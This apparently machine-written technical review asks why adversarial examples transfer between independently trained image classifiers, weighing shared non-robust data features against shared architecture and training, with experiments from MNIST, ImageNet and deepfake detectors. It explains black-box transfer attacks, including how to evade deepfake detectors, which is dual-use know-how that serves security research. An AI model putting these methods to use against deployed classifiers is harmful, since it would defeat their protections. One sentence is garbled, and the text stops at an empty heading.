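# Why independently trained classifiers share adversarial directions: common data features or common architecture and training

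## The two explanations and what each predicts

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it while a person sees no change of class. The perturbation size, ε (epsilon), caps either the change to any one pixel (the L-infinity measure) or the overall length of the change across all pixels (the L2 measure). Such changes can make an image classifier misclassify nearly every test image, even if it classifies nearly all the original images correctly.

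Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that one made on a source model often fools a target model that was not used to make it. An attacker can therefore prepare the attack on a substitute without access to the target, which accounts for much of the practical interest in the subject. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual measure, the fooling rate Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target model. The survey distinguishes untargeted transfer, where any mistake by the target model counts, from targeted transfer, where the target model has to give the wrong class the attacker chose.

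Transfer needs explaining because the weights of separately trained networks have little in common. The networks start from different random numbers, see their training images in different orders, and may have different architectures. If an adversarial example exploited a quirk of one network, we would not expect a second network to share it. There are two competing explanations. The shared-feature explanation is that both models rely on the same patterns in the data, patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. The geometric explanation is that similar architectures, initial weights and training procedures make models sensitive in similar directions, whether or not those directions predict anything.

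### Why transfer follows gradient alignment

A classifier's loss measures how far its output is from the correct label. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient, the direction in input space along which the loss rises fastest. An early method, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel once by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This single step underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

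The standard attack is now projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD starts at a random point within the size limit, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves any pixel that is past the limit back to it, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In the 2017 experiments, PGD runs from 100,000 random points around each example ended at similarly high losses. This is the reason for treating PGD as a stand-in for any attack that uses only gradients.

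Call the source model A and the target model B, and write g_A and g_B for their input gradients at the same image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much an attack on A should hurt B. Under an L2 limit, the change that raises A's loss most, to first order, is a step of length ε along g_A. B's loss at the changed image is roughly its old loss plus the inner product of that step with g_B, so that

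rise in B's loss ≈ ε × ‖g_B‖ × cos(g_A, g_B)

where ‖g_B‖ is the length of B's gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A direct attack on B would gain ε × ‖g_B‖, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's effect that survives the move from A to B. At a cosine of 0.1 a tenth of it survives.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten eights and nines from MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each source on a separate 5,900, using linear and kernel support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks, and repeated the experiment ten times. Pairs of models with a higher cosine yielded more similar perturbations, and the damage from a transferred attack came closer to that of a direct one. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the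 Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are.

The formula has a second factor, the length of the target's gradient, so transfer rates can be lower where the cosine is higher. For example, *FlyHack* (2026) compared fifty networks wired like the fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. The mean cosine was 0.14 among the fly networks and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size with different seeds (the seed is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data). When the perturbation was scaled to each source model, attacks transferred less often among the fly networks (0.15) than between the convolutional ones (0.29). At one fixed perturbation size, they transferred more often among the fly networks (0.61) than between the convolutional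 ones (0.50). The convolutional figures come from only three pairs of networks, so they only illustrate the point.

The formula is also limited because it is first-order and uses only the gradients at the starting image, while PGD takes many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that cosines fall after the first few steps of an iterated attack, as the attack fits the image to the source model. A cosine measured on clean images is therefore a better guide to small perturbations than to large ones.

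Researchers usually report the average cosine over many images, scaling each gradient to length 1 first, as in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). Interpreting this average requires knowing what chance alone would produce. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so they have 3,072 dimensions and the standard deviation is about 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 therefore looks tiny but is more than five standard deviations above chance. Gradient alignment here means a cosine above the chance level.

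That baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely. If both models' gradients were confined to the same 98 dimensions but otherwise random, the cosine between them would have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a single cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable. Averaging over images only partly helps, because a model's gradients at different images are similar. In a linear model they all lie along a single line, so a thousand images provide only one independent sample of the cosine, and getting more samples requires more pairs of models.

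### A fragile feature that every model finds

The shared-feature explanation owes its precise form to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function from inputs to numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

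E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data distribution: the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it passes the same test after an attacker has done the worst that the size limit allows,

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

with δ the perturbation. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Standard training, which fits ordinary examples, rewards correlation with the label and is indifferent to whether an attacker could reverse it. Since the non-robust features belong to the data distribution, Ilyas and colleagues argue, models trained on independent samples will tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature for one model will reverse it for another.

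For example, suppose a classifier uses two measurements, x1 and x2, with independent, normal noise. The class means are +1 and −1 for x1, with a variance of 0.25, and +0.1 and −0.1 for x2, with a variance of 0.0004. The classes are ten times closer together on x2, but the noise is twenty-five times smaller (a standard deviation of 0.02 against 0.5). Used alone, x1 gives the wrong class 2.3 per cent of the time, and x2 does so about three times in ten million. Ilyas and colleagues use the same kind of Gaussian model, in which the best classifier weights each measurement by its class mean divided by its variance. Here the weights are 1/0.25 = 4 for x1 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for x2.

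The weight vector (4, 250) points within one degree of the x2 axis. Two models trained on samples with no example in common will differ a little through sampling error, but their weight vectors will point in almost the same direction. Even if one model had the weights (4.4, 225) and the other (3.6, 275), the cosine between them would exceed 0.9999. A typical positive example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.1, has a score of 4 + 25 = 29. Lowering x2 by 0.2 changes the score to 4 − 25 = −21, and both models give the wrong class. An attacker who changed only x1 would have to shift it by more than 7 to get the same result.

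Under the formal definitions, x1 is a robust feature and x2 is a non-robust one. At a perturbation size of 0.2, the usefulness of x1 falls from 0.89 to 0.72, while that of x2 falls from 0.98 to −0.98. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the general rule that, for linear features, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus the perturbation size ε times a constant that measures the feature's fragility. This constant is 0.89 for x1 and 9.8 for x2.

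Goh looked for features like x2 in real images, using the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The candidate features were the directions along which the images vary (the singular vectors of the data). The more fragile directions were less useful, and none was both fragile and strongly predictive. But Goh could build a feature that was both by adding up many fragile directions, each weakly correlated with the label. So x2 is better understood as a sum of this kind than as a pattern one could point to in a photograph.

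Adversarial training fits the classifier to examples that an attack perturbs during training, which changes the weights. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the robust classifier behaves as though every measurement had extra noise, which grows with the perturbation size. Their formula includes a quantity λ that falls as the perturbation size rises. At 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become about (2.3, 0.94), so x1 dominates. The shortest perturbation that changes the typical example's classification then grows from 0.12 to 0.97, but accuracy on ordinary data drops to about 98 per cent because the classifier relies less on x2.

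### Directions that the data do not occupy

The geometric explanation also has a linear example, in which the attack exploits nothing in the data. Suppose a classifier has score w · x and its training images all have a coordinate of zero in some directions of input space. The gradient of the loss with respect to w at any one example is a multiple of that example, so each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training images to w. These combinations have no component in the directions where the images are zero, so the weights there keep their random initial values however long training lasts. The usual exception is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

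Let two models learn the same part, of length 1, and let each keep a leftover initial part of length 3. Each weight vector then has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10, and the cosine between the models is

(1 + 9ρ) / 10

where ρ is now the cosine between the two leftover parts. With the same seed the leftovers are identical and the cosine is 1. With independent seeds ρ is close to zero and the cosine is 0.1. If the architecture gave the leftover parts a cosine of 0.5, the models would have a cosine of 0.55. That last value is a stipulation, since nothing in gradient descent on a linear model produces it; it stands for whatever a network's design might do to push its leftover sensitivities the same way.

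For an image with a score of 1, a perturbation of length 0.32 along the source model's own gradient flips the source model. The same perturbation flips a target model with the same seed. A target with an independent seed flips only when the length reaches 3.2, and one with the shared architecture flips at 0.57. The leftover directions carry no information about the class, because their value is zero on every ordinary image of either class. With independent seeds, the attack mostly exploits a quirk of one trained model, an adversarial bug.

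*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie on a linear subspace. If ℓ of the d input dimensions hold no data and k of the m hidden neurons respond to a given image, then with high probability the gradient's component perpendicular to the subspace is at least √(kℓ/2md) long. The bound does not depend on the labels. With half the neurons active and 98 of 3,072 dimensions occupied, it is about 0.49, compared with initial weight vectors of length about 1. The figure of 98 is loosely based on CIFAR-10, where that many principal components carry 90 per cent of the variance.

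Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single direction can flip the network's answer on any image in the subspace. The theorem requires far more empty dimensions than neurons. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, this allows only about eight hidden neurons, far fewer than any classifier in use has, although they regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent from a random start can reach zero error on ordinary data and an adversarial error of at least 95 per cent. The perturbation size at which this happens shrinks as the number of empty dimensions grows.

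If this mechanism is right, smaller initial weights should make networks harder to fool. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, dividing the first layer's initial weights by larger and larger factors, and attacked 200 points in each case. Smaller weights did make the networks harder to fool when the attack could leave the data subspace, but made almost no difference when it was confined to that subspace, so leftover weights do not explain all of the vulnerability. Photographs also do not lie exactly on a subspace. The remaining 10 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over some 3,000 directions, and training does move the weights in those directions, though slowly.

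Weight decay can increase agreement between independently trained models by shrinking the leftover part of each. Melamed and colleagues show that it multiplies this part by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size and λ here is the strength of the decay. In the linear example, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 46,000 steps cut the leftover part tenfold, from 3 to 0.3. The models become less vulnerable, and the cosine between independent seeds rises from 0.1 to 0.92, because the part that both learned from the data now makes up nearly all of each. Higher alignment after weight decay would therefore not be evidence that the alignment comes from leftover directions.

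### Where the predictions differ

The two mechanisms can operate in the same network. Ilyas and colleagues say as much: they claim that non-robust features produce adversarial vulnerability, and they allow that other phenomena may produce it too. In the linear setting both contributions fit into one expression. If two models share a learned part of length S and have leftover parts of length L with cosine ρ, the cosine between the models is

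(S² + ρL²) / (S² + L²)

The S² in the numerator comes from the data, and the ρL² comes from architecture, seed and training. A measured cosine of 0.55 could come from S = 1, L = 3 and ρ = 0.5, as above, or from S² = 5.5, L² = 4.5 and ρ = 0, in which case architecture would contribute nothing to it.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers the example of unoccupied directions, because the score w · x as a whole correlates with the label and loses that correlation under a small perturbation. Goh objected that this definition is too loose. The two explanations differ only on whether the attack direction predicts the label by itself.

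Experiments can distinguish the two explanations by changing one factor at a time. Changing only the training sample, with the same seed and architecture, is a weak test because both explanations predict that alignment should survive. Changing the seed as well makes the test stronger. The near-zero cosine between the convolutional networks in *FlyHack* fits leftover weights that differ from seed to seed, but it would also fit networks that had found different features, and the result comes from only three pairs. The most direct test is to train a new model on adversarial images labelled with the attack's target class, rather than measure cosines. Ilyas and colleagues base much of their argument on this experiment. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

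| What one changes | Shared-feature explanation | Geometric explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample, same distribution | Alignment stays, because the new sample contains the same predictive patterns | Alignment stays if the seed and architecture stay |
| Distribution | Alignment falls as far as the useful non-robust features differ | Alignment stays, provided the new data leave the same directions unoccupied |
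| Architecture | Alignment stays between designs that can learn the same features | Alignment falls towards the level that the learned part alone supplies |
| Seed | Alignment stays | Alignment falls, unless the architecture gives the leftover parts a common direction |
| Training objective | Alignment changes if the new objective favours other features, e.g. when adversarial training suppresses non-robust ones | Alignment changes if the new objective alters the leftover weights, e.g. through weight decay |
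| Labels of adversarial images, from the true class to the attack's target class | A new model trained on them classifies ordinary images better than chance | A new model trained on them does no better than chance on ordinary images |

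## Models trained on disjoint data

If two models shared adversarial directions only because they had seen the same images, training them on different images should end the transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks, each with two hidden layers. Two networks learned from the first half, one with 100 units in each hidden layer and the other with 123 and 456. The third learned from the second half and had 100 units in each hidden layer. Each network classified its own half without error and misclassified about 2 per cent of the MNIST test images. They started their attacks from the test images.

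### The two halves of MNIST

The attack is older than PGD. For each image, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation, in L2 length, that made the source model predict a given wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the model's loss for the wrong class. Perturbations had no fixed size limit, so the source model's error is 100 per cent by construction. The perturbation's size, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, averaged about 0.06 for all three networks.

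An example made this way lies just past the source model's decision boundary, and a target whose boundary is slightly further away will still classify it correctly. So Szegedy and colleagues also lengthened each perturbation by 60 to 70 per cent, to a size of 0.1, without changing its direction. The table shows how often the target was wrong.

| Source network | Target network | Error at size 0.06 | Error at size 0.1 |
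|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 100-100, second half | 100-100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 123-456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | All three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

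Random noise of the same size barely raised the error above the usual 2 per cent, so the targets were not fragile to just any change. Transfer between the halves was modest at the smaller size, where the target got 5 to 8 per cent of images wrong, including the 2 per cent or so it would have got wrong anyway. The stretched perturbations are stronger evidence, as they fooled networks trained on the other half 22 to 50 per cent of the time.

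Changing the training images reduced transfer more than changing the widths of the layers did. Between the two networks trained on the first half, the stretched perturbations worked 96 to 98 per cent of the time. One plausible reason is that a network that fits 30,000 images perfectly also learns patterns that occur in that sample by chance. Two networks trained on the same half would share those patterns as well as the ones that recur in both halves. There was only one network of each kind, and transfer between the same pair was 43 per cent in one direction and 27 per cent in the other, so small differences in the table mean little.

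The first-order formula for transfer roughly estimates the alignment these numbers require. If an image is equally far from the two models' boundaries, a perturbation k times the minimum length flips the target when k times the cosine reaches 1, so at k = 1.6 the cosine has to be about 0.6. In the linear example of unoccupied directions, the attack had to be ten times the minimum length to flip a target with an independent seed, but only 1.8 times when the architecture gave the leftover weights a common direction. The MNIST result is therefore hard to explain by independent leftover weights alone. It is compatible with either shared features or leftover weights aligned by the architecture.

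Szegedy and colleagues also compared models trained on the same data, this time perturbing the training images. Adversarial examples made on a 100-100 network fooled a 200-200 network 6.6 per cent of the time, and those made on the 200-200 network fooled the 100-100 network 20.3 per cent of the time. Noise of size 0.1, larger than either attack, fooled neither. The similarity between the 6.6 per cent and the 5.9 per cent in the table above does not show that disjoint data left transfer unchanged, because both networks in the shared-data comparison had already fitted the images under attack, so those images probably lay further from the boundaries than test images do. The two networks trained on the first half are the better baseline for measuring the effect of the split.

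The shared-data results also depend on the size of the perturbation. It took perturbations of size 0.14 to make a linear classifier with very strong weight decay misclassify every image, and these fooled the two sigmoid networks 47 to 48 per cent of the time. Perturbations of size 0.06 from a linear classifier with weak weight decay fooled them 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent difference in alignment between models is therefore due to perturbation size.

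The networks had no training examples in common, so memorising the same examples cannot explain their shared directions. Identical starting weights cannot explain them either, at least for the 123-456 network and the network trained on the second half, because their layers have different sizes. Weight decay also limits the effect of any weights left over from initialisation. The corner pixels are black in every MNIST image, so only weight decay acts on the first-layer weights for those pixels. Szegedy and colleagues trained with weight decay until the optimiser converged, and at a true minimum those weights would be exactly zero. In practice the decay was weak and the optimiser may have stopped before reaching a minimum, and the argument does not apply to pixels that are black in almost every image.

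Training on disjoint halves of the data does not show whether networks share adversarial directions because of the data or because of their architecture and training. Both halves come from the same distribution, so they contain the same predictive patterns and leave the same directions unoccupied. All three networks are also fully connected, with two sigmoid layers, and were trained with the same optimiser. The results do support the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are not just the result of overfitting to a particular model or training set. To explain why such examples exist, they guessed that the examples form a set of very low probability that lies close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. That guess does not explain why two networks would agree on the direction.

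### Why a second sample gives a similar direction

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) hypothesises that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same training set. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different subsets of the data, because otherwise it would not generalise, and stable weights lead to stable adversarial examples. On this account, the near-linearity comes from the architecture and training, and the particular weights come from the data. To test the hypothesis, the researchers made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier and to a shallow network of a different, nonlinear kind. They concluded that linear behaviour accounted for a significant share of the errors that carry over between models, though not all of them.

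For models that really are linear, it is possible to prove a version of this. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, start with a set of points that a linear classifier can separate without error. Of all the classifiers that do so, one leaves the widest gap between the classes, and its weight vector w* has a known form. It is a sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label and by some number αᵢ of zero or more,

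w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

Now take any other classifier, with weights w and offset b, that also gets every point right, and let γ be its smallest margin, so that yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ for every point. Because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, adding the offset changes nothing, and

w · w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

Every classifier that separates the points therefore has a positive cosine with w*. Moving a positive example far enough along −w* makes all of them misclassify it, regardless of how their weights were obtained.

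Charles and colleagues then extend the result to two classifiers that learn from independent samples of n examples each, and that may make some errors. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is a single direction that fools both classifiers on a common set of points. That set includes, from each sample, at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples. Here ρ is the largest share of its own sample on which a classifier fails to reach a score of 1 on the correct side, B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and R is the largest length of an input. With n = 30,000 as in the MNIST halves, no low-scoring examples and BR = 10, the bound covers about 24,300 examples from each half. Once BR reaches about 80 it covers almost none.

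The shared direction is the weight vector of a classifier that labels every point in the common set correctly. It therefore predicts the label, as the shared-feature explanation requires, and the proof does not rely on a common seed or training procedure.

The theorem does not limit how far one must move along the direction, so the change need not be small. An attacker also does not normally know w* and instead uses the source model's own gradient. Two classifiers can each have a positive cosine with w* while having a cosine of zero with each other. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the natural attack on one linear classifier leaves a second one's answers unchanged.

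They have a comparable result for networks only when all the networks classify the same training set correctly and have two layers, with non-negative weights on the last. They also show that directions that fool these networks fool linear classifiers too, but the reverse need not hold. The 2013 results on shared data show the same asymmetry. Examples made to fool the two sigmoid networks also fooled the linear classifier trained with weak weight decay 29 and 38 per cent of the time, while examples made for that classifier fooled the networks 2 and 4 per cent of the time, at similar perturbation sizes. The linear classifier's own error rate of about 7 per cent accounts for part of the gap.

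### Models with no class in common

Two halves of MNIST differ only by chance, so a harder test is to train the two models on different classes. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, did this with ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They built 30 broad classes, each from five ImageNet classes (e.g. "large vehicle" from ambulance, school bus, snowplough, tow truck and trailer truck), and divided them into two groups of 15. The source models learned one group and the target models the other. In the first test, the two groups had obvious counterparts, such as small vehicles in one and large vehicles in the other. In the second, the source group contained all four kinds of dog, and the target group contained all the cats and road vehicles.

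A targeted attack needs a class to aim at, but the source model has no output for the target model's classes. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore ran images from the source model's classes through the target model and recorded its predictions. It classified many images of trains, for example, as large vehicles. An attacker can then push an image towards "train" on the source models in the hope that the target model will classify it as a large vehicle. They call "train" the proxy class in this case.

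They compared two attacks, both with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, ten steps and the same pair of source models (a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121). The output-based attack lowers the source models' loss for the proxy class, much like targeted PGD. The intermediate-layer attack uses small extra classifiers trained to recognise the proxy class from the activations at several layers of each source model. It changes the image so that these classifiers predict the proxy class, while also moving the activations away from their original values.

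For the target class "large vehicle" and the proxy "train", the intermediate-layer attack produced the intended answer 44.8 per cent of the time, averaged over six target architectures. The output-based attack managed 8.1 per cent. Choosing other proxies for the same target class changed the results a great deal:

| Proxy for "large vehicle" | Output-based attack: any error | Output-based attack: intended class | Intermediate-layer attack: any error | Intermediate-layer attack: intended class |
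|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle (first test) | 26.3% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Train (second test) | 29.5% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Boat (second test) | 27.5% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 6.3% |
| Boat (first test) | 25.2% | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |

One reason for the difference between the attacks is that the output-based attack fits the source model's exact boundaries between its own 15 classes, which the target model does not have. The layers before the output of the two models are more likely to have something in common.

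Inkawhich and colleagues favour features in the data, such as the scaly texture of lizards and snakes, over similar architectures as the explanation for this common part. The proxies are the best evidence for their view. In the second test, the source models, target models and attack are the same for "train" and "boat", yet one proxy works seven times as often as the other. It is not clear why the kind of object should matter so much if similar architectures merely made the networks sensitive in similar directions. The features also predict a class, since the extra classifiers had learned to recognise the proxy from them. If a change within the size limit can switch a feature on, the feature is by definition non-robust at that limit.

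In the first test, the intermediate-layer attack with "boat" as the proxy almost never made the target models predict "large vehicle", but it still made them wrong 60 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may come from generic sensitivity, which the geometric explanation covers. The tables compare only the two attacks, so it is hard to tell how many errors random noise of the same size (16/255) would have caused.

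If similar architectures were driving the transfer, the ResNets and the DenseNet should have been the easiest of the six target architectures to fool, because the two source models came from those families. Averaged over the ten pairs of target and proxy in the second test, the intermediate-layer attack produced the intended class 18 to 19 per cent of the time on the two ResNets and 21 per cent on the DenseNet. It did slightly better on the two architectures from other families, with 23 per cent on a VGG network and 24 per cent on a MobileNet.

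A further experiment used source models trained on ImageNet to attack models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. One of the three targets was a ResNet-50, the same design as one of the sources, and the intermediate-layer attack had its lowest targeted success on that model for 14 of the 20 pairs. There is no sign that sharing a named architecture helped these attacks, but the results don't rule out a benefit, because some target models are easier to fool than others whatever the source.

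However, all the networks in these tests are convolutional, and the same training code produced every network in the tests on ImageNet groups. Convolutional layers with similar training might pick up similar textures from almost any photographs. The two groups of classes also come from one collection, so their images share cameras, sizes and habits of framing. The results make it likely that predictive content carries over between models with no classes in common, but they don't show whether a very different kind of network would have learned the same content from the same photographs.

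### Varying how much the models share

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, tested whether transfer rises steadily as the overlap between two models' classes and training images increases. They gave the source and target models the same architecture and separately varied the share of classes in common and the share of training images in common within those classes. Every model learned half of the available classes from a training set of constant size. They attacked with PGD, using up to 1,000 steps, and measured success as the drop in the target model's accuracy on the shared classes. For each data set, they then correlated success with the two kinds of overlap.

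| Data set | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The direction of the effect of shared training data changes from one data set to another. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better in some settings when the two models shared no training images than when they shared all of them. On CIFAR-100, it did better when the models shared fewer classes. When they shared few classes, the results also varied widely between the five repetitions. Richards and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suspect that two problems are mixed together, since the source model is used to attack images and has also been trained on classes that the target model has not.

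A modified attack gave clearer results. At each step, it hides a random selection of the source model's class scores, repeats this 100 times and averages the resulting perturbations, so the attack cannot depend on any one class the source model was trained on. With this attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and transfer rose smoothly with the proportion of training images the models had in common. Architecture was constant within each data set, so it cannot account for the rise. This agrees with the results on the MNIST halves, where attacks transferred far better between networks trained on the same images than between networks trained on different images from the same distribution.

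I would not be an honest summary to call this a test of small perturbations, though.

The L-infinity limit was 0.3, about five times the limit in the ImageNet tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size is plainly visible in a colour photograph.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

None of these experiments varied architecture, training data and starting weights together in a way that allows a fair comparison of their effects. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, come closest. A deepfake detector is a classifier that decides whether an image of a face is real or made with AI software. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The backbone is the main part of the network, and a small classifying layer follows it. Three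 backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches. Pretraining taught each backbone either ImageNet classes or face recognition. Four of the training sets each covered one family of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth combined all four.

They then made adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated images on each detector, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59. An attack succeeds when a target that had correctly flagged the image as fake now classifies it as authentic. To isolate the effect of the backbone, they fixed the pretraining and training data of the source and of the target, compared pairs with the same backbone against pairs with different backbones, and averaged the differences over all such settings. They estimated the other effects with the same kind of matching.

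The comparison used two attacks, AutoAttack (here a set of three standard attacks) and CW-EOT. CW-EOT optimises the perturbation to work even after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise, and it pushes the image some way past the decision boundary. The table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

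| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Under AutoAttack, the backbone matters most and shared training data adds little. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both matter more than the backbone. These effects are large relative to the average success rate over all pairs, which was 7.2 per cent for AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent for CW-EOT. Leaving out any one backbone or training set did not change the main pattern.

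Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar local sensitivities, that shared data leads them to similar non-robust cues, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. If so, both explanations are partly right. A perturbation that must survive rotation and noise plausibly cannot depend on details specific to one network and has to use something more general. But the researchers did not measure gradients or internal representations, and the two attacks differ in several ways at once, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

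Detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining started from the same pretrained weights. This was true in 40 of the 90 matched settings used to estimate the backbone effect, so that effect combines a shared design with shared starting weights. The training-data effect does not include shared starting weights, because no pair used to estimate it had both the same backbone and the same pretraining. Under CW-EOT, sharing training data still added 19 points. The pretraining effect comes mostly from pairs with different backbones, which cannot have started from identical weights either. However, the two kinds of pretraining differed in their training objective and later tuning as well as in their images.

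Detector pairs with "shared training data" were trained on the same images, while the other pairs were trained on different families of manipulation. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of common examples from that of a common distribution, as the MNIST halves were meant to do. All 60 detectors also learned from the same authentic images, so even the pairs with different training data shared half of the task.

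That common half may help to explain why dissimilar detectors remained so vulnerable to attacks made on one another. For each target, Mamede and colleagues removed every source with the same backbone and every source whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. They then counted an image as vulnerable if any remaining source, under either attack, had produced a version that fooled the target. On average, 64.5 per cent of images were vulnerable. This measure is generous, because a target trained on a single family of manipulation faced 60 attempts per image, and many of the remaining sources had the same pretraining as the target.

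Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration once, always with the same seed. The intervals in the table come from leaving out one detector at a time, so they measure how much the averages depend on the choice of detectors, not how much two runs of the same configuration would differ. The seed is the only factor in the table of predictions that the study does not vary. Two detectors with the same training set may have seen their images in the same order, in which case part of the apparent effect of shared data would be due to the training procedure.

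## Training on adversarial images with the wrong labels

Transfer rates measure how often two models share an adversarial direction, but not whether that direction predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training on adversarial images. Suppose a perturbation that makes a network classify an image as a dog adds a feature also found in photographs of dogs. A new network trained on many such images, all labelled "dog", should then learn to recognise real dogs. If the perturbation only exploits a quirk of the first network, the new network should learn nothing about dogs from it.

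### Building the two training sets

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. For each training image, they then picked a target class and perturbed the image using targeted PGD, which lowers the network's loss for that class. They ran 100 steps of length 0.1 and limited the perturbation to an L2 length of 0.5. Finally, they labeled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network on these images alone, again in the standard way, and measured its accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with their correct labels.

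A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. A person looking through the training set therefore sees ordinary photographs, most of them with the wrong label.

In the random-label set, the target class is a random choice from all ten classes, including the true one. In the shifted-label set, it is the next class in a fixed order, so cats are labelled "deer" and trucks, the last class, are labelled "aeroplane". Ilyas and colleagues built the same two sets from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. There they allowed perturbations of length up to 3.

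Researchers normally tune training settings on held-out data, but the held-out part of a relabelled set is mislabelled in the same way as the rest, so accuracy on it poorly predicts accuracy on ordinary images. For each set, Ilyas and colleagues searched separately over learning rates, batch sizes and the use of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops). Such a search can overfit the test images, so they also tested the new networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs of the same ten classes.

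### Why shifted labels are the harder test

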